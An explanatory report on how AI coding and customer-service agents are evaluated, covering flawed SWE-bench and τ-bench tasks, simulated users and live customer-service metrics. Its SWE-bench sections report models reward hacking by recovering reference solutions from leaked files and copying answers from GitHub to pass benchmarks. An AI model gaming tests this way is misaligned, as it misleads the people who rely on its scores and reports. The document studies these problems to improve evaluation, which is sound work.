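A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out, and the username fix is only a few characters long. But memory helps most on tasks with unfair tests, where a model trained on the original fix can reproduce a function name or setting that any other solver would have to guess. The last few points on an old benchmark are therefore especially hard to interpret, because a model could gain them by becoming a better programmer or by having been trained on more of the answers.

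### The replacement had the same problem

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its public set of 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI first used an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

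OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Both of its audits, and one by an outsider, supply examples:

- **Overly strict tests** reject working code because its author built it differently from the original. One SWE-bench Verified task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python code show what type of value each item holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails.
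- **Underspecified prompts** leave out something that the tests check. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function that finds roots. The original pull request had fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three.
- **Low-coverage tests** let unfinished work through. A task from NodeBB, a program for running web forums, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature.
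- **Misleading prompts** tell the agent to do something that the tests will reject. A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows entries in a table of contents with one space before a vertical bar. The tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The NodeBB example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which appeared the day after OpenAI made its recommendation. It reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help, that found many tests barely checked the required feature. The audit also found incorrect tests in a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The original programmer had accidentally made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". SWE-Bench Pro copied the tests from that version, so an agent could pass only by reproducing the bug.

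Most of these flaws come from using old pull requests as benchmark tasks. The people who wrote the tests wanted to check one change, and they already knew how they had made it. They could also discuss anything unclear with each other, which an agent can't do during a benchmark.

A model could score 80% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks can still be passed. Low-coverage tests make a task easier. A model can also cheat, or sometimes guess or remember a requirement that the task doesn't state.

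### Passing without solving the task

Models sometimes satisfy the tests without solving the task. In training, raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early training run, 12% of all attempts in one set of coding tasks recovered the reference solution from files the developers had left accessible. Those attempts made up 43% of those that earned a reward, so the model was partly practising how to look for the answer. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

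Copying can inflate benchmark scores too. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. The other 114 had added nearly 16 percentage points to its score on the 731 tasks.

### What developers use now

OpenAI named no successor to SWE-Bench Pro, and developers now use several benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already switched its coding index to DeepSWE in June 2026 because models could copy answers on SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the switch raised the score of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, from 65 to 76 points, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. A company using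 the index to choose between the two could have made a different choice in July than in May without either model changing.

Another option was to repair the old benchmark. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing suspected flaws in SWE-Bench Pro. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original instructions solved the task from the new text alone. The rewrite was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checked whether the tests required anything the new instructions didn't state.

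They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. In total, they changed or removed 66% of the benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading setup or the environment, and another 15 needed only rewording or extra detail.

On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, but the tests can still pass bad work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for patches that pass the tests without solving the task and found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. This shows what the tests would accept from an agent trying to game them, and ordinary agents may rarely submit such patches. The repair had focused on instructions and grading software. When the engineers found tests that were too weak, they nearly always discarded the task instead of writing better tests,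 so any weak tests they missed are still there.

Other new benchmarks are designed to measure what SWE-bench leaves out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code against criteria that open-source maintainers wrote to decide whether they would merge it. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These aren't merge rates, the tasks are deliberately hard, and Cognition sells a coding agent. Still, the contrast with scores above 95% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro suggests that models newer than those METR studied still have much room to improve at writing code that maintainers want.

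Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents short instructions, like a message from a colleague, and has a second agent write tests to fit each submitted solution. A solution therefore need not fail because it uses an unexpected function name, but its result depends partly on how well the second agent writes the tests. The benchmark also scores how closely the code follows the project's existing practices.

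Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, so models are much less likely to have seen the answers than with public code. The best model solved 38.8% of the tasks. However, there are only ten tasks, and outsiders can't easily check the tests without access to the code.

Any of these may turn out to have flaws of its own, so *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail listing known flaws, unstated requirements in the tests and the results of checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on the cleaner tasks. A buyer could then see how much of a model's lead depends on bad tests, though the audit trail wouldn't fix those tests.

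### What tests still do well

Tests remain very good at catching regressions. The program's old behaviour usually determines the right answer, so the agent doesn't have to guess what somebody wanted. But a regression test that fails at random can cause a correct patch to be rejected. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks that required a whole file of tests to pass, because an unrelated failure anywhere in the file would have counted against the agent.

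Tests are also useful for comparing models when the difference is large. Every model faces the same flawed tasks, so many of the errors affect them all similarly. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 (99.4%) is clearly ahead of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 (87.2%), but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 (99.1%) is too small to mean anything. Even on the 51 hardest tasks, Opus and Fable differ by only three tasks.

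Flaws don't always affect every model equally, though. *SWE-ABS* added stronger tests to SWE-bench, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which took it from first place to fifth. That agent had evidently benefited more from the weak tests than some of its rivals had.

The biggest advantage of tests is that they take little effort to rerun. Sixty-four attempts at each of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's first audit produced 8,832 verdicts without anyone having to read the code. By comparison, METR's maintainers reviewed fewer than 350 patches in all. Repeated runs also help to find bad tests, because a task that a strong model keeps failing is a good place to look for one.

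## How do benchmarks score a customer service agent?

Benchmarks mostly check what the agent did to the company's records. Many complaints end in a change that a program can inspect, such as a refund, a new flight or a frozen bank card. Sierra, which builds customer service agents, used this idea in τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark released in June 2024. It introduced a third version in *τ³-Bench* (March 2026).

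Each task has a written policy for the agent to follow, a database, tools for reading and changing its records, a simulated customer, and one correct final state of the database. The first version had 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

### A refund from start to verdict

As a τ-bench task, the refund for the broken kettle would go roughly like this, with invented names and amounts:

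1. A program loads a fresh copy of the shop's database. It shows that Ana Ruiz paid by card for a $45 kettle and a $30 toaster, and that both have arrived.
2. The simulated user gets private instructions. It is Ana Ruiz, the kettle is broken, and it wants the money back on the card. It will keep the toaster, and it wants to know how much it will get.
3. The agent gets the shop's policy and a set of tools. The policy requires it to confirm the customer's identity, refund only items that have arrived, and get a clear yes before changing anything.
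4. The simulated user complains about the kettle. The agent asks for an email address, finds the account, reads the order, describes the refund and asks whether to go ahead.
5. The simulated user agrees. The agent calls the refund tool, which records the return of the kettle and $45 owed to the card. It then tells the user the amount.
6. The simulated user ends the conversation. The program compares the database with the correct end state, in which the kettle is coming back, the card is owed $45 and nothing else has changed. It also searches the agent's messages for "45".

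According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the agent passes if the final database is identical to a single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the required information. The agent can otherwise phrase things as it likes and look up records in any order. Requiring an identical database also rules out any other changes, which serves the same purpose as the pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench.

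### What the database doesn't record

Small changes to the kettle conversation show where this check works and where it doesn't:

| What the agent does | Verdict | What the shop would probably think |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds the kettle quickly and politely | Pass | Good |
| Refunds the kettle after asking for the same email address four times | Pass | Poor service |
| Refunds the kettle without waiting for a yes | Pass | It broke the policy |
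| Announces a refund but never calls the tool | Fail | Very bad |
| Refunds the kettle and adds a $5 voucher as an apology | Fail | It depends on the shop |

The check is very good at catching an agent that talks well but does nothing. But it doesn't measure tone, clarity or how much effort the customer needed, which companies try to measure in live service. An agent could explain the refund so badly that Ana has to ask three times what will happen to her toaster, and still pass.

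The search for "45" is also crude, because it would find the number in "you won't get the $45 back". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that graders of this kind account for words like "not" and for agents that list every possible answer.

### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles the same kind of refund every day needs an agent that gets it right every time. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task, averaged over the tasks. (This differs from the similar-looking pass@k, common in coding, which needs only one success in k attempts.)

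If an agent has a 90% chance of success on a task and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But an agent that averages 90% on a whole benchmark can have a very different pass^8, because some tasks are harder than others:

| Chance of success in one trial | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
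| 100% on nine tasks out of ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The first agent is unreliable at every job, while the last does nine jobs in ten correctly every time and always fails at the other one. The difference matters in practice because a company using the last agent could send that one job to a person and automate the rest.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), by Banerjee, Lan and Cao, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 85.5% of tasks on average over three rounds. It passed 78.2% of tasks in all three rounds, compared with the roughly 63% expected if every task had been equally hard. GPT-4o's first results on τ-bench's shop tasks showed a larger gap. It passed about 61% of tasks in one trial and 25% in all eight, where equal difficulty would have given 2%.

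The 43% figure does apply to a slightly different case, in which eight customers with randomly chosen requests contact an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on average. The chance that it serves all eight correctly is 43%, no matter how its failures are spread across the requests.

### When the customer has to act

In the first τ-bench, the simulated user could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers also have to do things. For example, a customer may have no mobile data because roaming is off in the company's system and airplane mode is on. The agent can turn on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The simulated user therefore has its own tools for operating a simulated phone.

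Barres and colleagues assembled these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, one or more that fix it, and one that checks whether the phone works. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirmed that each task had a solution and that the problem remained until every fix was in place.

The grader checks only whether the phone ends up in the required condition. This is more lenient than comparing the whole database, since the agent can reach that condition in different ways, but it could also miss an unnecessary change made along the way.

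GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone tasks. To find out why the phone tasks were so hard, Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the customer's phone directly. GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 points, and the score of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose by 25. The models could often work out the repair but failed to guide somebody else through it.

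τ²-bench measures some of the clarity that the kettle task misses, because an agent that gives confusing instructions may leave the phone broken. But it only tests this with simulated users. Barres and colleagues wrote two characters for them, a 41-year-old office administrator and a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. As expected, the agents tended to do worse with the librarian. But they did no better, and sometimes worse, when the simulated user had no character description, so the descriptions aren't a simple way to make a task easier or harder.

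### Company documents and phone calls

By May 2026, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) were describing τ²-bench as increasingly saturated, meaning the best agents scored too high for it to distinguish between them well. The benchmark's third version is harder.

The first test is set in a bank, where the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, it might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of these tasks. When Sierra gave the model exactly the documents it needed, the score rose to only 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the problem. Several stronger models have come out since then, and they would probably score well above 25%.

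The other addition is voice, with a simulated user who speaks with an accent, interrupts, and calls from places such as a noisy café. *τ-Voice* (2026) compared voice agents with text agents on the same 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. GPT-5 solved 85% in text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Agents often misheard one letter of a name or email address, couldn't confirm who was calling, and failed everything that followed.

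The comparison exaggerates the effect of voice because GPT-5 could reason at length before answering. Sierra reports that text models without such reasoning solved about 54% of tasks, which is close to the best voice agent's score with clean audio. Background noise and interruptions account for most of the remaining difference.

The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an AI can build the customer service agent. A coding agent gets a company's records, existing code, a limit on running costs and a client it can question. It must build a working service agent, which then talks to simulated users that the coding agent has not encountered. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced service agents that passed 23.9% of these conversations. The coding agents asked the client almost no questions and tended to deliver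 the first design that ran.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some airline customers in τ-bench ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues realised that an agent could pass these tasks without reading the request. They tested one that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

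GPT-4o could score lower than an agent that never replies because it sometimes made changes it shouldn't have. The impossible requests are therefore useful for testing whether an agent can resist a persistent customer. But an agent can pass without looking up the ticket, understanding the rule, or replying at all, so a pass doesn't show that the customer received good service.

To avoid rewarding an agent that does nothing, a benchmark can also check whether the agent explained its refusal. Otherwise, it can at least publish the do-nothing score next to the others, since a score of 50% is less impressive when an agent that does nothing scores 38%. The phone repair tasks in τ²-bench mostly avoid the problem because the phone starts out broken and stays broken if the agent does nothing.

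### Wrong answers in the answer key

Many of the original airline tasks also had errors. In *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, researchers at Princeton University list known problems in 24 of the 50. Their cleaned set, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. In some of the discarded tasks, the answer key had the wrong passenger details or included a flight cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Others included requests to change flights on dates that had already passed.

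Another audit, *SABER* (2025), found contradictory booking rules at the airline and missing details at the shop. In one case, the customer wanted to pay "with the credit card" but had more than one. If Ana had two cards and the instructions didn't specify which one to refund, an agent could make a reasonable refund and still fail.

The highest score on Princeton's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, is 56%, or 28 of 50 tasks. Only 26 tasks were free of known problems, so the top-scoring agents must have passed at least two faulty ones. Princeton also removed one agent's results because its instructions included examples from the test. The leaderboard covers only models from 2025 and no longer adds new ones.

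Sierra responded with a March 2026 release that corrected wrong answers, clarified ambiguous requests and tightened the grading, using outside audits such as one by Amazon and corrections from Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used the corrected version, counts more than 75 fixes to the 165 airline and shop tasks. If each fix was to a different task, Sierra changed nearly half of them, so scores from before and after the release shouldn't be compared directly.

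The repaired tasks have critics too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) used AI judges to rate how well the parts of each task fit together, from 1 to 10. For the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, two judges gave average scores of 3.5 and 4.5 for the match between the request and the expected behaviour, and 5.3 and 3.8 for the match between the expected behaviour and the policy. These scores are about as low as those for test sets the researchers generated with small, weak models.

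I̶t̶ would be a mistake to conclude that most of the tasks are still wrong.

τ³-bench usually states only the final outcome, such as whether the airline should approve a cancellation, while the other test sets spell out each step. Koren and colleagues point out that this lowers the scores for consistency. They also checked the judges against only one person's ratings of 50 tasks, all from the other test sets, and found moderate to strong agreement.

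Their finding about coverage doesn't depend on how the expected behaviour is written. The judges looked for requests that would break each rule in the airline's policy, and only 31% to 46% of the rules had at least three such requests. An agent could therefore ignore many of the rules without losing many points. Coverage is low partly because 50 tasks can't easily test every rule three times.

### Simulated customers and real ones

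Even with a correct answer key, the simulated user can make a task impossible. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated user. They found mistakes in 47% of airline, 40% of shop and 16% of phone conversations. Most were harmless, but mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of shop and 6% of phone conversations, for example because the user asked for something that contradicted its instructions.

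The simulated user's mistakes limit how well any agent can score. If they ruin 13% of airline conversations at random, a perfect agent would pass 87% of single trials, and its pass^8 would be 33%. The real limit is probably higher, since the mistakes may cluster in a few confusing tasks and newer models may make fewer of them. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate of mistakes on phone tasks to the simulated phone, which leaves the user less room to improvise.

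An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference of nearly 9 points is larger than many of the gaps between competing agents. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the customer, while *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

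Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with people. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o had solved the hardest tasks in none of five simulated runs and the easiest in all five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria read the customer's instructions and chatted with the agent.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. With simulated users, it averaged 50% because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. The overall score was only about five points off because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Seshadri and colleagues measured the size of the difference between the success rates with real and simulated users at each level, and the weighted average was 15.1 points.

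On tasks the agent never solved with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of this gap is probably luck, since an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Luck explains this drop less well, because the average shop task had a simulated success rate of about 68%, so a second set of simulated runs would be more likely to score above 60% than below it. Still, there were only three tasks at each level.

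The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. A benchmark with one polite simulated customer can't reveal a gap like this. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

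GPT-4o was an old model by the time of this study, and newer agents may cope better with the way people write. The participants were also acting, with no faulty product or lost money of their own, so actual customers could differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did.

### Checking more than the final record

Two benchmarks from October 2026 keep the simulated user but add checks on how the agent reached its result.

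Banerjee and colleagues work at Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, the kind that companies use to keep customer records. CRM-Agent-Bench has 555 tasks in nine areas of business. Each task uses some of six families of checks, which for the kettle refund might be:

- **Actions:** the agent calls the refund tool.
- **Arguments:** it enters the kettle, not the toaster.
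- **Order:** it confirms Ana's identity before it makes the refund.
- **Response:** it tells her how much she will get.
- **Final state:** the database shows $45 owed to her card.
- **Prohibitions:** it doesn't open another customer's account or change records that have nothing to do with the refund.

An AI judge grades the agent's response, and ordinary programs do the rest of the grading. The agent must pass every check in the task. It fails if it tries to use a forbidden tool, even if the software blocks the attempt.

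In one conversation, an agent charged a customer $15.50 for a purchase. Its reply was right, and it made the required calls in the required order. But it completed the checkout twice, so the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155, an error that only the check on the final state caught.

The 16 systems tested passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues analysed most closely, a grader that looked only at the replies would have given scores 10.5 to 11 points too high. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56.4%, compared with 77.2% for travel, the next hardest. The top eight systems were within three points of each other, which is too close to rank them on one run each. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both its second and third rounds, but 30 tasks had different results between the two.

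On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, the systems obeyed every prohibition 91.2% of the time but passed the whole task only 66.8% of the time. The do-nothing problem applies here too. An agent that does very little will break very few rules, so a benchmark that reported only the 91.2% would make such an agent look careful.

*CXBENCH* (2026), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, focuses on procedure. Its 120 tasks come from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, where regulations often specify what a company must tell a customer. For example, when an American customer reports a banking error by phone and the bank wants it confirmed in writing, the bank has to say so during the call and provide an address. An agent that omits this can still file the dispute correctly, so the database would look the same either way.

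Yu and colleagues turned such rules into 53 "rule cards", which specify when each rule applies and what in the conversation would show that the agent followed it. Programs check things like the order of events, and an AI judge checks what the agent told the customer. The outcome and the procedure get separate verdicts.

| | CRM-Agent-Bench | CXBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 555, in nine areas of business | 120, in six regulated fields |
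| Requirements | Whatever checks each task includes | The right outcome and the right procedure |
| Role of the AI judge | Grades what the agent told the customer | Decides whether the agent's words followed the rules |
| Systems tested | 16 | 7 |
| Range of scores | 64.3% to 83.6% | 2.5% to 21.7% pass on both outcome and procedure |

In CXBench, agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they reached it and followed the procedure in only 13.8% of runs. Four out of five runs with the right outcome therefore failed the benchmark's own standard because the agent didn't follow the procedure. Counting procedure also changed the ranking of the models. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tied on outcomes at 77.5%, but GLM-5.1 passed on both outcome and procedure in 21.7% of its runs, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek. The seven models tested did not include any of the strongest available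 in October, which might do considerably better.

In 329 of the 466 false accepts, the AI judge was the only part of the grader that recorded a failure, so an overly strict judge could have created much of the gap. The available evidence suggests that the judge was slightly lenient instead. An expert reviewed 120 conversations and found that the agent had followed the procedure in 27. The judge passed 33, including 10 that the expert had failed, and it failed 4 that the expert had passed. However, Yu and colleagues had used these same conversations to improve the judge. The expert was also a software engineer, not a lawyer, and a failed check doesn't establish that the agent broke the law.

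The score also depends heavily on which rules the benchmark includes. Normally, CXBench's own software submits a form after the customer confirms it, and GPT-5.4 passed on both counts 20.8% of the time. When the agent had to submit the form itself, GPT-5.4 passed only 0.8% of the time. That rose to 18.3% when Yu and colleagues removed the checks on how the form was submitted.

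## How can a company tell whether a customer was really helped?

A company can't tell from any single number whether a customer was really helped. A test with a simulated customer includes a correct final database to compare the result against, but a company has no such reference for a real customer. When somebody with a broken kettle closes the chat window, the shop can see that the conversation ended and whether a member of staff took part, but not whether the customer left because the refund was on its way or because they had lost patience.

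Companies therefore use proxy measures, which differ in how they count a customer who gives up. Definitions vary by company, but the first four below broadly follow *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide from Fin, which makes a customer service agent.

| Measure | What it counts | What happens when a customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | Enquiries that never reach a member of staff, including those of people who only read a help page | Success |
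| Containment rate | Conversations with the AI agent that end without a handover to a person | Success |
| Resolution rate | Conversations in which the agent dealt with the customer's problem | Failure in principle, but it depends on who decides |
| Repeat contact rate | Customers who come back about the same problem within a set time | It looks like success unless they try again |
| Satisfaction score | Answers to a survey after the conversation | Often nothing, because they don't answer |

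### One month, three success rates

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 contacts in a month. It passes 300 to a person, and 150 customers give up partway through. Another 120 get an answer that doesn't work and return within a week. The agent solves the problem for the remaining 430.

| What the company counts as success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No person took over | 1,000 − 300 = 700 | 70% |
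| No person took over, and the customer stayed for an answer | 700 − 150 = 550 | 55% |
| The same, and the customer didn't come back within a week | 550 − 120 = 430 | 43% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The company could also divide the 430 by the 700 contacts the agent kept, which gives 61%. If another 500 people read a help page and left, the company could report a deflection rate of 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%.

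A real company couldn't be sure that even the 43% were helped. It would know only that 430 people got an answer and didn't contact it again, and some of them might have thrown the kettle away and bought the next one elsewhere. Handovers and repeat contacts aren't always failures, either. An agent should pass a suspected fraud to a person, and a customer may come back only to ask when the refund will arrive.

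The choice of definition can matter just as much in a real experiment. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test that randomly assigned 2,674 users to the old or new version of a live assistant. With the new version, the share of replies that sent a user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered to do so fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the share of users who were handed to a person hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. A company that counted only the replies would have greatly overestimated the staff time saved.

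### Why not just ask the customer?

Many companies ask their customers, some by requesting a rating from one to five. Others use the net promoter score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't.

Most customers don't rate the service they receive. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which customers rated only 17% of 680,676 chats. With so few responses, ratings could give a very inaccurate picture of overall satisfaction if happy and unhappy customers aren't equally likely to reply.

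Suppose 600 of 1,000 customers are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 25% of the others answer, the company gets 60 good ratings and 100 bad ones, so only 38% of the answers are positive. If the response rates are reversed, 79% are positive. The true figure is 60% in both cases, and the overall response rate is close to Alibaba's.

Staff can also influence who answers customer surveys. The consultancy EY reports seeing employees send them only to happy customers. At one retailer, employees scanned the codes on receipts and filled in the surveys themselves.

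An AI agent's score also depends on which customers it hands over to people. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people. Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 customers would recommend it and 30 wouldn't. Its score, the percentage who would minus the percentage who wouldn't, is 40. If the agent hands over 20 of the unhappy customers, its score rises to 75 even though its answers haven't improved.

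Gupta and colleagues at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, tested a new agent for card delivery problems against earlier versions. Its net promoter score was 37 points higher, and the share of customers it served without a person rose by 29 points. Since it handed fewer customers over to a person, the trick above can't easily explain the improvement.

The new agent's score was still 10 points below that of Nubank's expert staff. The real gap may be larger, because the staff receive the cases that the AI can't handle, and those customers may already be annoyed.

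### When the company and the customer want different things

Suppose a customer drops and breaks a kettle, then asks for a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. The customer may give one star to an agent that politely refuses, as the shop wants, and five to one that wrongly pays the refund. The database checks in τ-bench avoid this conflict by treating the company's policy as the right answer, although the customer never agreed to that standard.

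Requests to cancel a subscription are even harder to judge. If the agent offers a discount and the customer agrees to stay, the company records a success. The customer might be happy with the discount, or might have agreed just to end the conversation. If they cancel a month later, a seven-day check for repeat contact will miss it. Better data could show how many customers later regretted staying, but the company and the customer could still disagree about whether the agent should have tried to change the customer's mind.

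Sometimes a measure that sounds neutral includes the company's preferences. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about T-Tech's referral bonuses. T-Tech doesn't want the agent to tell an invited customer how much the person who invited them will get. The AI judge that measures "hallucinations" also counts violations of such rules. An answer that states this bonus correctly could therefore count as a hallucination, even though the customer might find it useful.

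### What happened in real customer service

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 support workers, mostly in the Philippines, at a large American software company and its subcontractors. An AI tool suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had the tool with those who didn't have it yet.

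With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%. The most skilled got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure the length of each chat, how many chats a worker handled per hour, the share resolved, and the net promoter score from a survey of randomly chosen customers. But the subcontractors didn't record quality consistently, so the 15% figure comes from a smaller group of workers than the full 5,172. None of the main measures shows whether a customer had to come back the next day. The study is good evidence that AI can help customer support workers, but it can't show how well an AI agent would do on its own.

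Another Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found a similar pattern when AI suggested replies to human workers. Average ratings for the weakest fifth of workers rose from 2.18 to 2.98 out of 5, while those for the best fifth fell from 4.01 to 3.85. Some of this may be chance, because workers with unusually high or low past scores tend to score closer to the average later.

Wang and colleagues studied an August 2024 experiment in which AI answered customers directly. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. In one group, an AI agent handled standard questions while the workers supervised it and answered everything else. In the other, the workers answered every chat themselves.

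The standard questions took 16.8% less time in the AI group, and customers were about as likely to contact Alibaba again within seven days. But ratings for those chats fell by 0.412 points on the five-point scale. Standard questions made up only 5.8% of chats, and ratings for the other chats rose by 0.091 points, apparently because workers could pay more attention to them. Across all chats, the change in ratings wasn't statistically significant. A manager looking only at the overall average would have seen faster service but missed the drop in ratings for standard questions.

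Wang and colleagues then divided the AI's 11,069 chats according to whether a person had stepped in. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone:

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Time taken | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person stepped in | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |
| Software flagged a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
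| A worker stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points, but uncertain | −0.524 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.928 |

The chats in the first row would count as contained. They were fast, and customers were no more likely to return than after talking to a person, but they rated the service almost a point lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated, not that it failed to solve their problems. That may be right, but some dissatisfied customers could also have given up instead of returning, which would lower the repeat contact rate even though their problems weren't solved.

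The comparison in the last row is less fair to the AI. It takes chats in which the customer was already upset and compares them with human chats that hadn't been selected for going badly. Some of the upset customers might have been just as unhappy with a person. Newer AI agents may also do considerably better than Alibaba's 2024 system.

### Counting mistakes as well as closed chats

T-Tech's test from 2026 is more favourable to AI. For eight days, the company randomly sent conversations either to its old scripted bot or to its new AI agent, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Stoianov and colleagues report these results:

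| | Old bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The agent also reduced the time staff spent per customer by 30.4%. It is encouraging that all these measures improved together, because you wouldn't expect reviewers to find fewer errors in the agent's answers if it had only become better at getting customers to give up.

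Expert reviewers were especially useful when T-Tech was choosing which agent to deploy. In an earlier trial, a version trained to imitate another model's answers closed 82.2% of conversations without a person. A separate version, trained with RL to make its answers match the evidence, closed 84.4%. Those rates are close, but the reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's conversations and 0.9% of the second's. A customer who gets a wrong but believable answer about a bonus may leave happy, so neither a survey that day nor the containment rate would reveal the error.

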